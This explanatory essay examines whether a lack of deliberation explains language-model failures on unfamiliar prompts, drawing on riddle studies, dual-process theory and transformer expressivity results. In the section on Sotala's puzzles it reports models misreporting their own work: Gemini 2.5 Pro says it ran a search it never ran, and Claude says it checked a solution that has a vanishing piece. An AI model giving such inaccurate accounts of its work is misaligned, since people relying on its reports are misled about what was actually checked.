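# Does a lack of deliberation explain why language models fail on unfamiliar prompts?

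## How does a language model work, and what is an unfamiliar prompt?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by picking a likely continuation, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. These models write fluently and solve hard problems, but they sometimes give absurd answers to easy questions, especially when a prompt differs from those they usually receive.

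One explanation, the deliberation hypothesis, is that models fail on unfamiliar prompts because they lack deliberation, which means working through a problem in steps that depend on earlier ones while checking, and if necessary rejecting, the first answer. Rival explanations attribute the failures to what was common in the training text, to superficial cues that models learn in place of the real task, and to abilities that models have but use unreliably. Language models now help to advance some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but this progress has not settled which explanation is right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, made with the help of AI, and find that the best models still miss some elementary questions.

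### How a model produces an answer

A model does not receive text letter by letter. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. A question about spelling therefore concerns units that the model never gets separately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and got 2 or 3 every time. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o five attempts at each problem. It could count how often one word occurred in every short paragraph they tried, but how often one letter occurred in only 15% of them. (OpenAI's o1 managed both, so tokens are an obstacle to counting letters and not a bar.)

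Given a row of tokens, the network calculates, for every token on its list, the probability that it comes next. One such run from input to prediction is a forward pass. In the standard design it goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. The program then draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the row and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

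P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over a vast body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The penalty at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the text reads "a pound of feathers and a pound of lead weigh the same" and the model gave "same" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the probability were 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. Training reduces the sum of these penalties. Every occurrence of a phrase adds to this sum, so a phrase that occurs a thousand times affects the weights far more than one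 that occurs once, unless developers remove the duplicates. The term training distribution therefore covers both the range of texts and tasks a model was trained on and how often each kind occurred.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training text well will generate errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, even if the text contains no errors. They turn the model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are small in the cases that matter. Birthdays are the clearest example, because no pattern connects a name with a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly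 once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Post-training follows pretraining and takes two main forms. In training by examples, developers collect good replies to prompts and train the model to predict them, with the same penalty as before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts, a grader scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader, which may be a person, a second model, or an automatic check that a number is right, determines which replies are rewarded. Kalai and colleagues object that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that admits it doesn't know.

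A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to later forward passes, so the steps give the model more computation and a place to record intermediate results. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) gives an example in which a model is asked which is heaviest: one pound of water, two pounds of bricks, one pound of feathers, or three pounds of air. The model first names air, then writes that the question may be a trick, recalls the classic riddle in which feathers and bricks weigh the same, lists the four stated weights, and settles on air. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many reasoning models have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much they write first.

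### What "unfamiliar" can mean

An unfamiliar prompt is an input unlike the model's training data. The technical term for inputs drawn from a different range or mix than the training data is "out of distribution." Writers on the subject often don't specify in what respect the inputs differ, but what we can conclude from a failure depends on it.

Sometimes only a prompt's wording is rare. Malek and colleagues asked models to pick out the negation of a logical formula, and replaced the usual single-letter variable names with random 20-character strings, which leaves the logic unchanged. On the most deeply nested formulas, o1's accuracy fell from 75% to 62%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with either kind of name, so the paper's claim that single letters are the best case for every model is slightly too strong.

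A prompt can also be unfamiliar because it asks for something people seldom request, such as sorting a list of cities by their last letters, even if every word in it is ordinary.

A prompt can also be unfamiliar because it is longer or more deeply nested than those the model was trained on, so that a familiar operation has to run more times. When Malek and colleagues had o1 choose which of four sets of values makes a formula true, it was always right on formulas with up to four levels of nesting. With up to twelve levels and the same set of 16 basic statements, it was right 35% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But long problems are also harder because each step is another chance to make a mistake, even if nothing about the problem is unfamiliar. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of getting a hundred steps in a row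 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. We therefore can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone whether mistakes accumulated or the model's procedure broke down outside the range it was trained on.

The format can also be new, as when a question's answer options are reordered or the prompt asks for the reply in an unusual layout. Brittleness means large swings in accuracy after changes that leave the problem and its difficulty the same. Finally, a model that acts over many turns can face a new environment, such as a game with unstated rules. Each sentence in the prompt may look familiar, but the model still has to find out what its actions do.

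### Why outsiders can seldom check

All of these senses compare a prompt with the training data, and almost nobody outside the companies can see it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Training data was among the topics they disclosed least about, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it published scores on. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index also changed its criteria and its list of companies, so the fall does not only reflect changes in company behaviour.

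European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimal common baseline. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reviewed the available summaries when enforcement began, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated version they used, and none names the sites it crawled itself. Researchers therefore can't use the summaries to check whether a given riddle was in the training text.

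Researchers therefore rely on indirect methods. One is to write a program that generates problems at random, as Malek and colleagues did. The exact problem is then almost certainly new, but its type may be very old. Another is to test whether a model has memorised a text. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which is good evidence that those riddles were in the training data. Failure to complete a riddle is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model, reproduced only one riddle nearly verbatim, but it closely paraphrased many others. Most claims that a prompt is out of distribution are therefore educated guesses.

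### What counts as a failure

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026), a survey, counts a response as a failure if it departs significantly from the expected logic, relevance or factual correctness. It also makes a distinction that is important for the deliberation hypothesis, between tasks a model plainly does badly and tasks it seems to do well until a small change to the prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one.

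The survey further divides plain failure into fundamental failures, which come from the design and training of language models and appear across many tasks, and limitations specific to a field such as moral judgement. It calls unstable success a robustness issue. These categories are useful but overlap. For example, it classes cognitive biases as fundamental failures but also says they appear as robustness problems. Calling a failure "fundamental" is also a claim about its cause, and wrong answers on a test are not enough to show that the architecture is to blame.

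Song and colleagues do report such arguments. They list weak inhibitory control among the fundamental failures. Inhibitory control is psychologists' term for the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for a different one. Some of the studies they cite give an explanation very close to the deliberation hypothesis. They attribute the weakness to next-token training, which on this view favours completing a pattern over deliberate reasoning.

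### One altered riddle, four explanations

Which is heavier, two pounds of feathers or one pound of lead? The feathers are, by a pound. In the well-known riddle, there is one pound of each, so they weigh the same.

Older models did fall for questions like this. *When Giant Language Brains Just Aren't Enough!* (2023) shows GPT-3 answering that two kilograms of bricks and one kilogram of feathers weigh the same because both weigh two kilograms. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) asked ChatGPT to compare a kilogram of feathers with a pound of lead. ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, even though it correctly stated in the same reply that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.

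An answer of "the same" to the two-pound question could arise in at least four ways:

- On the deliberation hypothesis, "the same" is the first answer to come up, and the model has no process that compares it with the stated amounts and throws it out.
- On the frequency explanation, the original riddle and its answer are so common in the training text that "the same" remains the most probable continuation even after the amounts change.
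- On the surface-cue explanation, feathers, lead and "which is heavier" together form a shortcut, a cue that went with the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right.
- On the unreliable-ability explanation, the model can compare two pounds with one, and does so on other attempts or in other wordings, but did not on this one.

Roitblat favours the frequency explanation and supports it with web searches. Two wordings of the pound-against-pound riddle returned 4,750 and 1,240 results, while his own version returned one, which was posted after the model he used had been trained. Search counts are a rough estimate of how often a wording appears in the training set, which nobody can inspect. They fit the surface-cue explanation equally well, because a cue becomes reliable by being frequent.

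One wrong answer cannot decide between the four, but larger sets of altered puzzles help narrow them down. Fascendini and colleagues made a small edit to each of 30 riddles to remove the trick, then gave both versions to nine models ten times each. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred human participants, who each saw six items, did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memory clearly explains some of the models' failures but not all of them, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same number of riddles but scored 86% and 35% on the altered versions.

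Malek and colleagues added a control that the riddle study lacks. They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with minimal edits, then rewrote 64 of the trivial versions in a new setting with the same logic. All nine models they tested on this subset did better after the rewriting; GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%. The models could evidently do more of the reasoning than they had shown before the rewriting, which counts against a plain lack of ability. The result is still consistent with the deliberation hypothesis, because the new setting removes the tempting wrong answer, and a system that cannot reject its first answer does well when that answer is right.

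Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their models ran in an extended reasoning mode, and their prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the models had little room to reconsider. Malek and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write more before they answer. OpenAI's o3 solved 74% of the 97 trivial puzzles and o1 solved 60%, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. But on 22 of the 97, o1 gave a wrong answer that matched the solution to the original, harder puzzle almost exactly.

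## What is the argument that models fail because they cannot deliberate?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story or a fantasy scene for several paragraphs. Sarah Constantin, a writer with a background in mathematics, responded with the essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). OpenAI's published samples looked normal to her when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she read them carefully. In one, unicorns have a distinctive horn and, a sentence later, four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when asked to look for flaws. Her own attention also varied with the subject. A sample on Spanish history, which interested her, seemed obviously absurd, while one on video games, which bored her, seemed fine.

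Constantin also suggested that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention, which includes explicit reasoning. She had started from the same intuition two years earlier in *distinctions in types of thought* (2017), where she admitted to having read little cognitive science. The GPT-2 samples fit her hypothesis but did not test it, and they concern the coherence of text that the model wrote freely. Constantin did not give GPT-2 unusual problems or claim that it would fail more often as prompts became less familiar. Others made that claim later.

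Constantin quotes a passage from the economist Robin Hanson that comes closer to this argument. Hanson uses "babbling" for talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations, such as which words go together and which combinations sound good. After years of marking essays, he reports that most students answer incorrectly when the correct answer to an exam question differs from the one these correlations suggest. The question about two pounds of feathers and one pound of lead has the same design. But Hanson was describing people, who may babble in one exam and reason well elsewhere, so babbling alone doesn't show an inability to reason.

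### Two kinds of thinking

Constantin's contrast resembles dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into two kinds. Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, summarise the version that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast, recognises patterns and reads situations as they arise. System 2 is slow and effortful, handles complex computations, and can override the impulses of System 1. Because System 2 takes effort, people often rely on System 1 when they shouldn't.

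Several psychologists doubt that there are two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. A chess master's move, for example, can be both fast and fully intended. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, often the same ones. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) asked people for one answer under time pressure and then for a second, unhurried one. Most people whose final answer was right had given it the first time, so slow thinking had not corrected their answer.

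Defenders of the theory had by then given up most of the list. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich proposed in 2013 that deliberation requires working memory and the ability to reason about a supposition separately from one's beliefs, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. On their view, deliberation is usually slow and conscious but need not be. Drossbucket's *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018) quotes Constantin's summary of decoupling as the ability to block out context and experience and just follow formal rules. To answer the feathers question, for instance, one has to set the famous riddle aside and compare two with one. This narrower version of the theory is more useful for AI than the fast–slow contrast because it specifies what a system would have to do.

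### How the theory came to be applied to AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, linked the theory to unfamiliar inputs. In *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, his slides for a December 2019 workshop, he labelled System 1 "Current DL" (deep learning) and System 2 "Future DL". Goyal and Bengio (2020) explained the reasoning in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, using the example of a driver. On the usual way home the driver can hold a conversation, but at a road block he or she has to concentrate and sometimes suppress a habitual reaction. If people handle new situations by thinking consciously, and deep learning is good only at habitual processing, then deep learning should do badly when conditions change. Goyal and Bengio added that a person can apply a new rule without practice after hearing it once, though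 slowly and awkwardly.

The argument depends on an analogy with a driver who meets a road block. The analogy shows how people cope with novelty, but it doesn't follow that a machine must cope the same way. A system with far more experience than any driver might have a habit that fits the road block.

In *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio (2024) later described a lack of internal deliberation as one of AI's long-standing weaknesses and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a form of AI that can deliberate. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 13% and o1 83%. He also noted that o1 still struggled with complex planning. The score comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation, because o1 had different training as well as more time to write. Competition mathematics is also a familiar kind of problem, so the scores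 don't show whether deliberation helps with unfamiliar prompts.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 and, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), compared it to fast thinking without a slow component to supervise it. The slow component would use the fast one as a subroutine, keep a working memory and organise the overall thinking. This claim is more specific than Constantin's because it attributes failures to the lack of supervision, even if the fast part is very good.

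*Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) describes a study by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, and two co-authors. They gave ten generations of OpenAI models questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One question asks when lilies that double in number every day will cover half a lake, if they cover all of it in ten days. The tempting answer is five days, but the right one is nine. Kosinski said the early models made mistakes because they lacked "internal reasoning loops" and so could not slow themselves down and analyse their assumptions.

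His results complicate this explanation. GPT-3 solved fewer than 5% of the questions when given them alone, and never reasoned in steps. When it was also told to use algebra, it always reasoned in steps, and its accuracy rose to about 30% without retraining. If GPT-3 lacked an internal loop, writing out the steps partly replaced one. GPT-4 got nearly 80% right with written steps. Even when the researchers prevented step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT outperformed the human participants, of whom fewer than 40% answered correctly. So a model that avoids a tempting wrong answer has not necessarily deliberated.

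### Marcus and the limits of training

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, makes a different version of the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025). He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He cites Apple's study of reasoning models on puzzles as evidence that long chains of thought do not remove this limit. On this view, a model could work slowly and still fail, because its slow work would have the same limits as its fast answers.

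Marcus's earlier examples point to more than one cause. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he reports that GPT-2 gave a total of five when one trophy was added to two on a table. He blames a failure to keep track of objects and events. GPT-2 also correctly named the language of someone who grew up in Athens, Rome or Shanghai. When Marcus tried five smaller places, only one answer fitted the pattern; someone from Mykonos, for example, spoke Creole. He suggests that the training text contained less about these places. Counting the trophies requires a short calculation, while naming a language requires recalling a fact, so the language errors support the frequency explanation and are little evidence about deliberation.

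Critics of the Apple study objected that many people also fail at its larger puzzles. If people who can deliberate fail at a long puzzle, a model's failure at it can't show that the model is unable to deliberate. Marcus replies that we should want machines to combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. He may be right, but that concerns what AI should achieve, not whether models can deliberate. His more relevant reply is that people fail because they run out of memory, and computers have plenty. However, a model works from the tokens in its context and cannot freely use all the storage of the computer it runs on.

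### Sotala's puzzles and the replies

Kaj Sotala's post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) contains the fullest recent statement of the deliberation hypothesis and a good set of objections to it. Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid, and asked for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in extended thinking mode, wrote that it had checked its solution several times, but one piece disappeared and reappeared partway through. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves and called its answer "carefully reasoned and optimized".

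The minimum is 15 moves. Each piece has to travel at least its horizontal plus its vertical distance to the target. For the six pieces, these distances are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 15, and a solution with 15 moves exists.

Other failures came from writing fiction. Sotala asked Claude for a plot in which two federal agents investigate a hospital, and it had them pose as health inspectors, although they had police powers and could have just walked in. Claude agreed once he pointed this out. He concluded that models apply a stereotyped pattern without checking whether it suits the case, and that they lack "some quality of actually looking at the problem". He added that failures also have other causes, including poor spatial reasoning and the lack of a suitable pattern.

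Sotala also reports a result that fits his conclusion poorly. When he first asked Claude in general terms how to solve such a sliding puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the actual puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. Claude already had the knowledge it needed, and an indirect question was enough to get it to use that knowledge.

Some commenters replied that people fail in the same way. Students who have learned to solve a puzzle often don't recognise it when its names and appearance change. Others thought the problem was a lack of memory, since a model's weights stay fixed after training and it can't build on what it worked out last week. Another commenter pointed out that it is very hard to tell a model that can't generalise from one that generalises unreliably, and that nobody has a principled test for what is out of distribution.

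Newer models soon solved the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 did it by writing a search program, and o4-mini-high also got the correct answer of 15 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described the same kind of search but wrote that running it gave 23 moves, though it had never run it. A chain of thought can therefore describe a check that the model never performed.

Sotala had said in advance that success on his examples would not change his mind, because developers can train a model on any published failure. The precaution is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to refute. A fair test therefore needs new tasks that no developer has seen. One commenter was already building such a test from randomly generated systems whose rules a model has to discover by experiment.

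Sotala changed his mind about reasoning models. He was initially about 70% confident that they would not change his conclusions, but ended at 30% at most. A commenter had argued that training on long reasoning might supply the feedback that models need to avoid such mistakes. While replying, Sotala noticed himself writing that he would look at the matter from the opposite angle, and realised that a model could learn this habit. A model could also routinely check whether anything it has written contradicts what came before. Since models often recognise a mistake when a user points it out, this check might catch most of the mistakes in his examples.

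He had also expected models to keep improving on tests while producing little that was new. The progress on the Navier–Stokes problem mentioned earlier shows that this was wrong for mathematics, but it doesn't address his doubt about tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

### The argument in numbered premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Put together from their statements, it runs as follows:

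1. A language model continues patterns from its training, which gives it a first answer to any prompt.
2. On familiar prompts this first answer is usually right.
3. On many unfamiliar prompts the first answer is wrong, and finding the right one takes dependent steps, with checks that reject whatever doesn't fit.
4. Models cannot carry out such steps and checks.
5. Therefore models do well on familiar prompts and fail on many unfamiliar ones.

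Premise 3 covers only some failures. If a model has seen a person's birthday once and not retained it, reflection will not recover the date. Nor will reflection help a model name the language spoken on Mykonos, unless it can connect Mykonos with Greece and Greece with Greek.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Even if the conclusion is true, it gives premise 4 little support, because the frequency and surface-cue explanations also imply that models do worse on unfamiliar prompts. Supporting premise 4 in particular requires cases where only the opportunity to deliberate changes, while the facts, the cues and how common the answer is stay the same. Kosinski's instruction to use algebra comes close to this, and it helped the models.

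### Three meanings of "cannot deliberate"

On the absence reading, models have no deliberative process. Riedmiller (2025) defends a version of this in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*. She classes neural networks as System 1 and programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules as System 2, and cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who describe current AI as a "giant pseudo System 1". A person who adds 385 and 493 and gets 892 can take more time when told of the mistake and find 878, but on this reading a model can only produce another answer without deliberating. This may be true of a single forward pass, but it is hard to defend for a model that writes out its steps, given GPT-3's gain and Claude's 15-move solution.

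On the trigger reading, models have a deliberative process but the prompt often fails to start it. This fits both of those results, as well as Claude's readiness to correct the plot about the health inspectors. The same issue arose with the nonsense questions people asked GPT-3. But accepting this reading means giving up much of the original claim. If a short instruction is enough to make a model reason, the model didn't lack the ability, and the deliberation hypothesis becomes a special case of the unreliable-ability explanation. It still specifies which ability is unreliable, and predicts that instructions to slow down will help more than other changes to the wording.

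On the training-bound reading, models do deliberate, but their deliberation consists of learned patterns. They check for the mistakes that checks in the training data usually looked for, and they break problems down in the usual ways. Sotala's original doubt about reasoning models was of this kind, and Marcus's argument leads to the same conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) applies the System 1 and System 2 labels, then suggests a mechanism that would fit this reading: written steps may help just because each one is small and makes the right answer more probable. If so, steps should help less when they are themselves improbable. This reading can explain both the successes and the failures of reasoning models, which is an advantage but also makes it easy to defend after any result. It also brings back the frequency explanation, since deliberation is limited by what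 was common in training.

### Does naming a missing faculty explain anything?

"Models fail at problems that need deliberation because they lack deliberation" can be an empty explanation if the only evidence for the lack is the failure. A student doctor in a play by Molière explains opium in the same way, saying that it puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Riedmiller warns of a related problem called "wishful mnemonics", a term that goes back to the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Calling a program's behaviour thinking or understanding may lead us to assume that the program works as people do.

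If we define a faculty only by its absence, the definition can also shift each time models improve. Educating Silicon's *System 3 thinking* (2025) grants that o1 and its successors have the slow kind of thinking, but proposes that people use at least one other kind that models still lack. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) divides intelligence into two capabilities and argues that improving only one of them, the generation of thoughts, gives diminishing returns. Either may be right, but if every advance leads to a new missing faculty, no evidence could refute this kind of explanation.

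The best reply is to divide deliberation into parts that one can test separately. Serial computation means carrying out steps that each use the result of the one before. A model that lacks it should fail on problems with long chains of steps, even if no wrong answer is tempting. Holding back the first answer matters when a problem is short but suggests a familiar wrong answer. Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles required this until rewriting them removed the temptation. Monitoring means noticing that a step or an answer doesn't fit. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell observes that AI systems lack a sense of when they should be confident. One can test for monitoring by planting a mistake and seeing whether the model finds it.

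Kosinski's figures suggest that a model can manage one of these parts and fail at another. Without the instruction, GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer about 80% of the time and the right answer less than 5% of the time. With it, the tempting answer fell to about 25%, but right answers reached only about 30%. Other wrong answers rose from 15% or a little more to roughly 45%. GPT-3 mostly stopped giving the tempting answer but then often failed to work out the right one. Claude's attempt at the sliding puzzle also shows a failure of monitoring. When Sotala asked what was going on in move 7, Claude found one error in it but missed the illegal move, which it repeated in its correction.

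I think most critics would have to grant that the reply answers the charge of emptiness. But once the parts of deliberation have separate tests, "models cannot deliberate" is too coarse to be simply true or false, because a model may compute long chains well but monitor them badly.

### What each explanation predicts

Four changes to an experiment help to separate the explanations. Researchers can raise the reasoning effort without changing the prompt. They can choose a version of the problem whose right answer is rarer in the training text but takes the same number of steps to reach. They can edit the problem so that a surface cue now points to a wrong answer, for example by changing one pound of feathers to two in the riddle about which weighs more. They can also give the model the same prompt many times.

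No single change distinguishes all the explanations. Breaking a cue lowers accuracy under nearly all of them, so altered riddles alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Breaking the cue and then raising the reasoning effort is more informative. A gain from more effort doesn't necessarily show that the model checked its answer, though, because a longer chain of thought gives it both more room to check and more opportunities to reach the right answer by luck. The predictions below are tendencies, and more than one explanation may hold for the same model.

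| Explanation | More reasoning effort | Rarer right answer | Broken surface cue | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation is absent | Little or no gain | Accuracy falls, since the model depends on its first answer | Accuracy falls and stays low | Mostly the same first answer |
| Deliberation is present but not triggered | Large gain, including on unfamiliar prompts | Accuracy falls at low effort, hardly at high effort | Accuracy falls at low effort and recovers at high effort | Right when the model happens to start working in steps |
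| Deliberation is bound to training patterns | Gain on familiar kinds of problem, little on others | Accuracy falls even at high effort if the steps are rare too | Accuracy recovers only where training included similar traps | Different working, often the same mistake |
| Frequency in training | Smaller gain for rare answers than for common ones | Accuracy falls at every level of effort | Accuracy falls if the old answer is more common than the new one | Errors lean towards the more common answer |
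| Surface cues | Little gain while the cue steers the reasoning | Little change while the cue still points to the right answer | Accuracy falls sharply, and errors match the cue | The same cue-based error nearly every time |
| Unreliable ability | Some gain, as the model has more chances to recover | Fewer attempts succeed, but some still do | Some attempts fail and others succeed | Right and wrong answers mixed |

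## What can a model work out without written steps, and what do written steps add?

Researchers have proved more about serial computation than about any other part of deliberation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates all the lists together, layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from the lists of earlier tokens. Information can therefore pass from token to token only once per layer, and the number of layers is fixed.

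### Three links and fifty links

Suppose a prompt contains a table of 100 entries that each send one number to another, including 7 → 42, 42 → 15 and 15 → 88. Starting at 7 and following three links leads to 88, and a model can find this in a single forward pass. At the last token, one layer looks up the entry for 7 and copies 42. A later layer looks up 42 and copies 15, and a still later one looks up 15 and copies 88. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the three can't happen in the same layer. Following fifty links this way would take at least fifty layers, so a network with forty couldn't finish.

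A faster method works on all the entries together. The first round finds where two links lead from every number, so 7 → 15 and 42 → 88. The second round joins these into jumps of four links, the third into jumps of eight, and after five rounds there are jumps of 32. Since 50 = 32 + 16 + 2, three jumps then cover all 50 links. A language model can use only part of this method, because each token receives information only from the tokens before it, and the model would also have to learn it in training. Still, the method shows that one step per layer is not a strict limit. Some limit remains, because longer chains need more rounds and the network has a fixed number of layers.

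In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a general version of this. A circuit of constant depth, built from simple gates that can count how many of their inputs are on, can reproduce any single forward pass of a transformer. The circuit gets wider as the prompt grows, but no deeper. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. It includes adding and multiplying numbers, but almost certainly not following links through a table of any size, solving systems of linear equations, or checking whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar. Most specialists believe TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these harder problems belong to, but nobody has proved it.

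The result holds only for inputs that are long enough, a caveat people often leave out when they cite it, and it doesn't specify how long. For a particular network, failures might start at 20 links or at 5,000. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve such problems easily when the input is short. So we can't conclude from the theorem alone that a given model will fail at 50 links, let alone at three.

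### How writing lifts the limit

Now suppose the model writes down each number it reaches. The first pass produces 42, which the program adds to the end of the row of tokens. In the second pass, the model looks up 42 and produces 15. Each pass has to do only one lookup, so a chain of fifty lookups takes fifty passes, and the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain. Mistakes can still accumulate, as on any long problem.

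Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a given number of written steps adds, compared with the length of the prompt:

| Written steps for a prompt of n tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (around ten for 1,000 tokens) | Possibly slightly more, though no concrete example is known |
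| About n | Also keeping track of anything with a fixed number of states that changes with each token, however long the sequence |
| About n² | Also whether a path of one-way links connects two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

A transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the number of steps it can write. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

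The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers, but the limits hold without these assumptions. The positive results also show only that some setting of the weights could do the computation. Whether training finds that setting turns out to be very important.

Written steps also make checking easier. Once all fifty numbers are in the row, a single pass can compare each one with the number before it and the entry in the table. These comparisons don't depend on one another, so they can all happen in the same few layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that grade reasoning in one pass. Such a grader can check a chain if each step follows from a few earlier ones by a short computation, but not if the chain skips serial work. Limited depth therefore doesn't explain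 why Claude overlooked the piece that vanished from its sliding-puzzle solution, since spotting it only required comparing one position with the next.

### Testing the limit on trained networks

He and colleagues also tested the theory with a task much like the table of links. An object can be in any of 60 orientations, the prompt lists a series of rotations, and the model must name the final orientation. If a standard conjecture holds, no constant-depth circuit does better on long random series than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

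They first trained small transformers without written steps, giving them the correct orientation after every rotation as a training signal. Networks with two layers could track about the first 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Making the series longer didn't change these limits. The networks could track more than one rotation per layer, presumably because they could combine neighbouring rotations before knowing the orientation they would apply to.

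Networks that learned to write down the orientation after each rotation got every series right, up to the longest length tested, 128. The researchers then replaced the written steps with filler just before the final answer. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing, so the extra tokens alone evidently didn't help. Filler lets each layer do more computation in parallel but adds no layers, so it can help only with problems that split into independent parts.

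Some of the failures in these experiments weren't caused by limited depth. When He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write only every second orientation, or fewer, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, even though networks of the same depth had tracked about 30 rotations without written steps. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input, but that doesn't explain this result, because a chain half as long as the input also grows with it. A better explanation is that the networks could have combined two rotations per written step, but training didn't teach them to. Similarly, on an easier set of rotations that a constant-depth circuit can solve, networks without written steps got only 25% right at the longest length, because training didn't produce that circuit.

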